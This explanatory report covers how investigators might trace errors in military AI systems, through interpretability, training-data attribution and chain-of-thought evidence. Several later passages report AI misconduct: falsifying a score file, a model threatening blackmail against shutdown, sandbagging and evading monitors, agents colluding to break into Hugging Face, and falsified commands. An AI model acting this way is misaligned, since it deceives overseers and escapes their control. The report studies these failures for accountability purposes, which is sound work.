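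A readable model can still be wrong. A scorecard would also have recommended the clinic if it had given enough points to a label that was three years old. Someone could have noticed that rule beforehand, but Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at spotting mistakes.

### What an investigator may infer

| Method | What it can support | What it cannot establish |
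|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Where to look in an image, if the map changes when the weights are random | That the highlighted object caused the output |
| LIME | Which inputs matter near this case, if repeated runs agree | What happens after a large change |
| Shapley values | How a score divides among inputs, given a specified replacement | Whether removing or changing one input would alter the decision |
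| Counterfactual explanation | One change that would have altered the output | That no other change would have done so |
| Controlled change and rerun | Whether this element made a difference to this output, and how often | Why the model reacts to it, or how it reacts in other cases |
| Readable model | The exact rule behind the output | That the rule or the data were right |

The first three methods are best for deciding what to test, and a rerun can then test it. If a trained model scored the school in Minab, an engineer with the same model and inputs could change the database entry from a military facility to a school and run the case again. A sharp drop in the score would mean that the wrong entry had raised the score as well as misled the planners. If the score stayed high, correcting the database might not have been enough to keep the school off Maven's list. The engineer could then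 restore the wrong entry and add a recent image of the football pitch, to see whether better imagery would have lowered the score despite the error.

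## Tracing an error inside the model and back to its training

Rerunning a model with changed inputs can show that a document led to an error, but not why the model responded to the document as it did. Investigators can look for the reason using mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained model. They can also use training-data attribution to estimate which training examples led to a particular behaviour. They need the model's weights for most of this work, and often the training data too.

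### Probes, sparse autoencoders and patching

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An engineer who has the model's weights can save these activations, but a person can't interpret thousands of unlabelled numbers by reading them.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. To test whether a model distinguishes clinics from barracks, researchers run it on several hundred descriptions of each and save the activations h from one layer. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

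p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for clinics and close to 0 for barracks. If the probe also works on new descriptions, the activations contain the distinction, though the model may make no use of it. Suppose a probe detected "clinic" inside a model that had recommended the building as a target. Investigators would then know that the information had got that far, and could look for the fault in later layers.

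Researchers can only probe for properties they have thought of. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations, produces its own list of properties. It is useful because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder converts h into a much longer list of features f, almost all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

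ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ, which penalises inaccurate copies and the use of many features at once. People then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label that feature, for example as "medical facility".

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the database entry reads "barracks" or "clinic". She then repeats the "barracks" run, replacing the activations at one layer and one token with those from the "clinic" run. If the recommendation disappears, the information at that point affects the output. This applies the but-for test inside the model and has the same weakness. If two parts of the network carry the same information, changing either one alone may have no effect.

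### An attribution graph from prompt to answer

Researchers at Anthropic combined these ideas in 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. They train a replacement model. A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process it at each token. The replacement keeps the attention layers but substitutes more readable features for the neurons in the MLP layers.
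2. For the prompt under study, they add a correction wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original's. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. They calculate what each active feature contributes to later ones, which is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. A feature with an activity of 2.0 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.
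4. They remove about nine-tenths of the graph's nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth, and then label and group the rest.
5. They change features in the original model and check whether its output shifts as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or found the state first and then the capital.

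In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated features that promote naming a capital city. The "Texas" and capital-naming features together promoted "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promoted "Austin" directly, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they instead replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is good evidence that the "Texas" step affected the answer.

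Lindsey and colleagues also traced a wrong answer, which matters more to investigators. Haiku named a famous paper when asked for one by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but he did not write it. When asked about a less well-known researcher, the model declined to answer. The team found features that promote declining and are active by default when someone asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name activated some of these familiar-name features, and when the researchers suppressed those strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper. The model apparently answered because it had features for his name, even though it could not supply a correct title.

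Something similar could have happened with the report on the Chinese ship if the ship's name or owner was familiar to the chatbot but it had no reliable information about the cargo. An engineer with access to the model's weights could suppress the familiar-name features and check whether the chatbot then declined to identify the cargo. But Lindsey and colleagues often had to change features far beyond their normal range to get an effect, and some tests failed. Activating the "unknown name" features, for instance, did not make Haiku decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. The mechanism they found is probably only part of the explanation.

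### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They published examples from that quarter, and even in those the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did.

One reason is that the replacement model is an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues measured a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent for Haiku's largest replacement, which had 30 million features, and 11.5 per cent for a small 18-layer model's. When they ran the small model's replacement without corrections, on text where the next token was not too obvious, its most likely next token matched the original's only half the time.

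The corrections make the outputs match, but they appear in the graph as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. In one test, Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled capitalization. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. Intercepted messages full of code words and transcription mistakes might cause the same problem.

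Freezing the attention patterns also means the graph does not show how the model formed them. Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, but the graph did not show how it picked the right option, because that happened in the attention layers. For the ship, a graph might show that the word "nuclear" came from a particular intercept, but not why the model used that intercept instead of the manifest.

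A replacement can also produce the right numbers through a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. An investigator should therefore trust a short link in a graph more than a long chain, and should test a long chain in the original model before presenting it as a cause.

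### Whether the explanation is unique

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a minimal part of a model's computation that executes a specific task. According to the paper, existing automatic methods for finding circuits ignore where in the text each component acts. This could matter for an intelligence report, since "no weapons, only medicine" and "no medicine, only weapons" contain the same words but have opposite meanings.

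A network may also contain several circuits that explain its behaviour equally well. Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) with networks small enough to search exhaustively. The networks had learned simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations.

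These were toy networks, but nobody can search a larger network exhaustively, so rival circuits there are hard to rule out. In a dispute over a strike, two experts could present different circuits that both pass the usual tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and shows how to change it. By that standard, the experts' disagreement matters only if their circuits imply different remedies.

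In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that classifiers built from sparse-autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The probes were almost perfect, even on disguised requests unlike those in the training data, where the other classifiers fell further behind. The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still considered them useful for exploring a model without a prior hypothesis. An investigator who already suspects that a model confused a clinic with a barracks might therefore start with a probe.

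### Reading words the model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, a newer method that needs no replacement model. The lens lists the words that a given activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

The researchers measure how a small change to the activations at layer ℓ would alter the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts:

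J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The researchers multiply an activation by J_ℓ and convert the result into a score for each token, as the model does with its final layer. The highest-scoring words sometimes appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" was among them before the model answered 8. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

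Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes using the lens to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. This is consistent with deliberate falsification, but the same word might appear when a model processes text about altered data. A stronger test would be to suppress the pattern associated with the word and check whether the model still edits the file.

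Anthropic ran that kind of test in another case. In an invented scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the scenario. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because the scenario looks like a test, which is a reason to be cautious about a targeting system's results in exercises.

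Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. According to Anthropic, the patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Most published findings about the lens come from Anthropic's work on its own models. However, the company has released the code, and *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

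### Audits with a planted flaw

Explanations of a real model are hard to check because nobody has the right answer to compare them with. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and ask others to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, in the software that scores answers during training. Four teams who did not know this had three days to discover the model's objective. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The result doesn't show how much the weights helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

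Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model. It answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient for soup. Features linked to the scoring biases contributed only weakly to this answer, and other routes, apparently formed in training, contributed more. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer became "vegetables". The weak contribution was therefore a but-for cause, and an investigator who followed only the strongest connections in the graph would have missed it.

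In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, across 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could then make ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and one correct guess counted as a success.

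| Audit | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams |
| Marks and colleagues | Prompts and answers only | 0 of 1 team |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat | Prompts and answers only | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, another model supplies varied text for completion | Text without chat formatting, no weights | 58.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, shifting activations towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

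The tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best tools that only supplied text. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model. Weights may still be useful to an auditor, because the agent sometimes hardly used a tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence, and a human expert or a stronger model might do better. The best text-based tool had the model continue plain text outside a conversation, which some commercial services don't allow.

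Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. When they used documents describing the behaviour, the best tool found the flaw in more than 80 per cent of runs. When they used example conversations, the tools helped much less. Real flaws come from neither procedure, so the percentages are a poor guide to the chance of finding one. The agent also knew that every model had a flaw. An investigator doesn't know this and may report a plausible flaw in a sound model.

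Someone investigating a failure already has a wrong output to work from, so the search is narrower than an audit for unknown flaws. The investigator can also check whether removing the suspected mechanism removes the error. A flaw found in an audit may be unrelated to the failure.

### Estimating the effect of a training example

Researchers could test whether a training example caused an output by removing the example, retraining the model and comparing the results, a method called leave-one-out retraining. If training on a million documents took one week, testing each document this way would take a million weeks, or about 19,000 years. Large language models are trained on far more documents than that, and each training run is very expensive.

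Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the output under investigation and θ* is the set of trained weights. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L shows how the loss changes with each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves around the trained weights, which helps estimate how far they would move without z. A large positive score means removing z should make the output less likely. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the loss on z′.

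Suppose a model with a single weight learns the average of ten numbers, nine zeros and a ten, so its weight is 1. Without the ten, the weight would be 0, a change of −1. With a standard squared loss, the approximation gives a change of −0.9. The estimate is close because this model is simple and fully trained.

The formula assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train neural networks that long. The Hessian is also enormous, with 49 quintillion entries for a model with seven billion weights, so researchers use rough substitutes.

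Even exact leave-one-out retraining can mislead, because its results vary with chance differences between training runs and it can miss the combined effect of several documents. If 50 documents make the same false claim, removing any one of them may not change the model's output, just as correcting one of two stale databases did not save the clinic.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed relatively poorly on several tasks and suggested that earlier successes may have been due more to the choice of cases than to accurate calculation. Sindlinger and colleagues tested the method more directly. They trained one model on a full dataset and another on the same data without any of the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. If only the first model learned the pattern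 or fact, the researchers knew it came from those sentences and could check whether influence functions found them.

On average, high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. Relevance varied with the subject, the size of the model and the approximation. The models were small, similar to GPT-2 from 2019, so the results may not carry over to the models the Pentagon uses. Results for larger models are not much more encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which the 500 highest-scoring documents included ones supporting the fact in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

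### Text that resembles an output

A simpler approach is to search the training data for text that matches the output. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released OLMoTrace, which searches the trillions of tokens of training text for the institute's own open models and finds word-for-word matches within seconds. Its developers warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output.

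Suppose the chatbot described the ship's cargo as "components for uranium enrichment", and a search found that phrase in a news article in the training data. The phrase is common enough that the model might have produced it without the article. It might also have come from an intercept in the prompt. Investigators should therefore search the recorded inputs first.

Conversely, the documents that caused an output may not resemble it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on data from which they had removed every example of an unusual English construction, such as "a beautiful five days". The model still learned the construction, apparently from related ones. Similarly, a model might connect Chinese ships with nuclear cargo because of thousands of articles about sanctions, none of which mentions this ship.

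Search tools and influence functions also serve different purposes. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which a standard keyword search was better than an influence method at finding documents that state a given fact. Such a search helps check where false information was available, but some documents it finds may have had little effect on the model, and it may miss documents that had a large effect without stating the fact.

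As with feature attribution, experts could choose the method that suits their side. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could do this even when other methods give negative results. A court could reduce this risk by having experts agree on the method before anyone sees the results.

### What a customer can do without the training data

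A government that buys a language model rarely receives the training data, partly because vendors treat it as a trade secret. The government can still find out whether training contributed to an error. An engineer could rerun the question about the Chinese ship with the same documents but make the ship Danish. If the chatbot reported nuclear components in 30 per cent of runs for the Chinese ship and 4 per cent for the Danish one, the model would be responding to the ship's nationality. It must have learned that response in training, although the test would not identify the examples responsible.

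A customer can learn more if it has trained the model further on its own material, a step called fine-tuning. One common method, LoRA, leaves the vendor's weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. If the error disappears when an engineer switches off the added weights, the customer's fine-tuning was a but-for cause. She can then remove a suspicious group of documents and repeat the fine-tuning, which costs far less than training the whole model. *In2Core* (2024) uses DataInf, a version of influence functions designed for LoRA. DataInf could help her choose which documents to test.

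Comparing versions can narrow the search too. If the vendor's March model makes an error with the recorded inputs and its January model doesn't, the customer can ask the vendor what it added between the two versions and have it search its training data. To avoid revealing secret documents in the request, the customer could first look for an unclassified prompt that produces the same error. An outside expert should check the vendor's answer.

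### From the laboratory to a classified network

None of these experiments diagnosed an error that had already caused harm in real use. The false paper title is the closest case, because Haiku was a commercial model and nobody had planted the error. But the researchers elicited the error themselves under controlled conditions and explained only part of it. The falsified score file was also genuine misbehaviour, but it happened during testing, and the edit was visible without the lens. Tracing Grok's remarks about South Africa to its system prompt did not require studying the model's activations.

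Investigators examining a language model on a classified network would need access to its weights as well as the records needed for a replay. Vendors may refuse to hand over the weights, or may run the model on government servers without letting the customer examine it. Investigators would also need specialists with security clearances, who are probably scarce.

Attribution graphs also require a replacement model. In May 2025 Anthropic helped make the method available for popular models with public weights (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The software, *circuit-tracer*, works with models that already have trained replacement features. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, a fraction of the size of leading models. The House draft's 30-day target for adopting new models would add to the work, because each model needs its own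 replacement features. The Jacobian lens is more practical because it requires only the weights and about 1,000 ordinary prompts.

Secret vocabulary also makes features harder to label correctly. People label features by looking at texts that activate them, and researchers normally use public texts. A feature labelled "shipping" might respond mainly to a code name that appears only in classified reports. Cleared staff would have to relabel the important features using classified examples and test the labels again.

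Image classifiers are a better place to start because they are usually much smaller than language models, and the government may own the labelled images used to train them. Suppose investigators suspect that 500 training images of clinics were labelled "barracks". They could correct the labels, retrain the classifier ten times to allow for chance, and run each version on the image behind the failed decision. If nine of the ten versions recognised the clinic, compared with one of ten trained on the old labels, the mislabelled images would very probably have been a cause of the error.

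## Whether a model's stated reasoning explains its output

Reading a language model's explanation of its answer is much easier than studying the model's activations, and most commanders and courts would start there. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can also ask a model to explain its answer afterwards, but that explanation and the chain of thought deserve different degrees of trust.

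### Before and after the answer

A chain of thought can help cause an answer, because every token a model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. Suppose the chatbot asked about the Chinese ship first wrote that an intercept mentioned centrifuge parts, and then reported a nuclear cargo. An engineer could test that sentence like any other input, by changing "centrifuge parts" to "pump parts" and rerunning the model from there.

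In 2023 researchers at Anthropic cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers often changed on some tasks, but on others they stayed nearly the same even with most of the reasoning missing, so the stated reasoning had little effect on those answers.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. A model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful because it had no effect on the answer, or because it leaves out something else that did, such as a leading question from the analyst.

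An explanation requested after a model has answered cannot have caused the answer. The model writes it by processing the conversation so far, including its own answer, and producing a likely continuation. A plausible reason is a likely continuation whether or not it is the true one, and a different model could write an equally good explanation from the same transcript. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the carrying method taught in schools, but its activations showed a different calculation.

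### Planting a cause and looking for it in the reasoning

To test whether a model's chain of thought omits a cause of its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of 200 such switches, the acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent.

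The approach goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. In one test, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always A. In another, they suggested an answer outright. Such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points on 13 tasks, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues. Turpin and colleagues also gave the models ambiguous stories about two people and swapped which of them had done what. The models sometimes blamed the same person both times, in line with a stereotype. Each time they cited whichever detail supported that answer, so a border officer who read only one of the explanations would have seen nothing wrong with it.

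Anthropic repeated the experiment in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. When the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so the length of a model's reasoning is not evidence that it discloses what influenced the answer.

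Other researchers got higher rates for DeepSeek-R1. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared it with a DeepSeek model not trained to reason, and *Lie to Me* (2026) tested R1 again.

| Test | Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek model without reasoning training | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
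| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| *Lie to Me* | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |

The rate for one model therefore ranges from 39 to about 75 per cent. *Lie to Me* suggests three reasons for the gap between its result and Anthropic's: its hints were more explicit, it defined acknowledgement more broadly, and the company hosting the model may have updated it. Investigators should not treat any of these figures as the chance that a particular text is honest.

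A factor's presence in the stated reasoning is more useful evidence than its absence. If a database entry appears in a targeting system's reasoning, an engineer can change the entry and see whether the output changes. But an entry that doesn't appear may still have decided the outcome. Even at the highest rate in the table, about one reasoning text in four omits a factor that influenced the answer.

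### When a model needs the text

A model can follow a professor's hint without mentioning it, but it usually can't do a long calculation without writing out the steps. Two studies from the summer of 2025, one by Google DeepMind and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore gave models hints that were hard to use, such as an answer hidden behind several steps of arithmetic. Models that used these hints almost always showed the steps in their reasoning. DeepMind also asked models to hide what they were doing from a monitor, and the models needed considerable help to succeed, such as detailed instructions written by people.

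A model's stated reasoning isn't necessarily more faithful on harder questions. Anthropic's models acknowledged using hints less often on harder questions, perhaps because a simple hint let them skip the difficult work. The reasoning is more informative about a factor when the model could not have used that factor without writing about it. If a system combines 40 intercepts into a timeline of a ship's movements, its text probably shows the important steps, including any wrong ones. But the system could be more suspicious of Chinese ships without ever mentioning nationality. Rerunning the case with a Danish ship could still reveal that tendency.

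### What a model can report about itself

When a model is asked about an earlier answer, it has access to activations for that text, so it could in principle report something true about them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in 2025. He recorded a model's activation pattern for a concept, added it to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. He could check the reply because he knew which concept he had added. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective setting. It hardly ever reported an injected thought when there was none.

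In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked the model whether the word was intentional. It usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model more often answered that the word was intentional and gave a made-up reason for it.

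The model's account therefore depended partly on its own earlier activations and was not just a guess from the transcript. But the model was easy to mislead, and a success rate of one in five under favourable conditions is far too low for an inquiry to rely on. An investigator can still ask a model to explain itself and treat the reply as a list of possible explanations to test.

### A model that became harder to monitor

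Safety teams at AI companies read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, a narrower purpose than explaining an answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving the user. Reasoning can be monitorable without being a complete account of the causes, provided it contains enough for a monitor to detect misbehaviour.

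At that time the outlook for monitoring models' reasoning was fairly good. OpenAI found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that training at the current scale did not seem to make them much harder to monitor. Asking a model follow-up questions also helped the monitor, if it read the reasoning behind the replies too. In March 2026 the company published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. It found this lack of control reassuring because it means a model will have trouble hiding anything in its reasoning.

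OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. Astra's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so the decline is not just a result of Astra writing less.

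The most worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation undetected, and it sometimes got past the monitors when told to carry out sabotage. Standard tests without such pressure also showed a decrease in monitorability, according to the passage of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking reasoning, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol did. But OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought. If the Pentagon moves to models like Astra, investigators will learn less from the reasoning than the 2025 experiments suggest.

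Training can make a model's stated reasoning a less reliable explanation of its output. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another model, scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader also reads the chain of thought and marks down any mention of cheating, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI therefore tries to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought.

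*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how OpenAI accidentally let graders see its models' reasoning during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. An armed force that fine-tunes a model could deliberately penalise reasoning that sounds alarming, and would then lose evidence it might need after a failure.

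### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The most detailed public diagnosis based on chains of thought is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It examines an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why.

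The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning text. Few investigations have such records. According to their reasoning, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information about an automated scorer. From their actions alone, the break-in might have looked like an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the right answer by other means, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answer.

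This account of the motive is tentative, as METR writes only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by it. The figures come from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model sorted their transcripts by apparent reason for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
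| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The categories overlap. When the AI model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and found the two main motives hard to tell apart. There is therefore good evidence that agents were interested in the scorer, but not for exactly how much that interest mattered.

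The transcripts are better evidence of what the agents had recognised before they acted. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An explanation requested after the break-in would have been much weaker evidence that the agent had recognised this beforehand.

The reasoning was also more intact than the record of actions. Agents falsified commands or results in at least 96 transcripts, all apparently in small tests. A search found no agents manipulating their own reasoning to fool the scorer. METR suggests that the agents may have learned in training that scorers don't read their reasoning, though it offers other possible explanations. If they did learn this, OpenAI's rule for graders helped to preserve the evidence.

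Some of the investigation's weaknesses came from its scale. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code with a harmless description. The researchers could not rule out that Sol had misled them deliberately.

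The investigators also depended on what OpenAI gave them. The roughly 285 transcripts available on their first two visits covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. They discovered the falsified commands on the third visit, after OpenAI had supplied a nearly complete set. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of reasoning to 30. METR states that the report notes any other removals that were important to its conclusions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong criticised the terms of the *Brief independent investigation* and called for the kind of access that crash investigators have.

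The biggest gap is that the investigators could not test what caused the break-in. A secret research model ran about 95 per cent of the agents, and OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so they could not rerun the test with solvable tasks, or tell the agents that nobody would read their transcripts, to see whether the break-in still happened. DeepMind's researchers could make changes like these when they studied the models that resisted shutdown. The impossible tasks and the mistaken assumption about the scorer are likely but-for causes of the break-in, but nobody has tested them.

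The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to cooperate in some situations, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry would involve trying to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the planned fixes address it. METR expects this could take weeks or months.

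### How well people explain themselves

People can't reliably report their own reasons either. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence in 1977. In one of their experiments, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Asked why, they mentioned the box or their mother's preference, not the words. In another, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, and praised its quality. When the researchers asked whether its position had affected their choice, almost all of them said no.

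Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using a theory of what usually causes such behaviour. Outsiders who had only heard about an experiment tended to give the same explanations as its participants, which is evidence against the idea that the participants had found the cause by introspection. A language model's later explanation of its output closely resembles these explanations, since someone else could have written it too.

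Kovite (2019), a military lawyer, applies this research to war in *I, Black Box*. She describes a study in which people picked the more attractive of two photographs. When the experimenter secretly swapped the pictures, people noticed only a quarter of the time, and otherwise they readily justified a choice they hadn't made. People explain their choices more accurately when the influence was noticeable and seems to them a plausible cause. So an officer can probably report that a radar warning prompted him to fire, but he is less likely to know that a week of attacks had made him mistake farm tools for weapons. Kovite suspects something similar led to a 2011 strike in Afghanistan on girls cutting grass with sickles.

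She concludes that people overestimate how well humans in control can explain their decisions, and that AI able to explain itself could give commanders a more accurate account. The first point holds up well. The second depended on research that was still under way in 2019, and the hint experiments have since shown that language models, like people, can give inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning.

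The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in the same year that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than officials, partly because they overestimate how transparent people are. This argument has some merit. An inquiry treats two uncertain accounts differently if it accepts an analyst's statement that she found the intercept convincing but rejects a model's output because nobody can prove why the model produced it.

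Some of the difference is justified, though. One officer's blind spot affects the cases he handles, whereas a model's can affect every unit that uses it on the same day. Investigators also have long experience of how people err and lie. They can question several people who saw the same events separately, but copies of one model don't provide independent accounts in the same way. Most importantly, engineers can rerun a preserved model but not a commander's decision, so it is reasonable to demand tests of the model.

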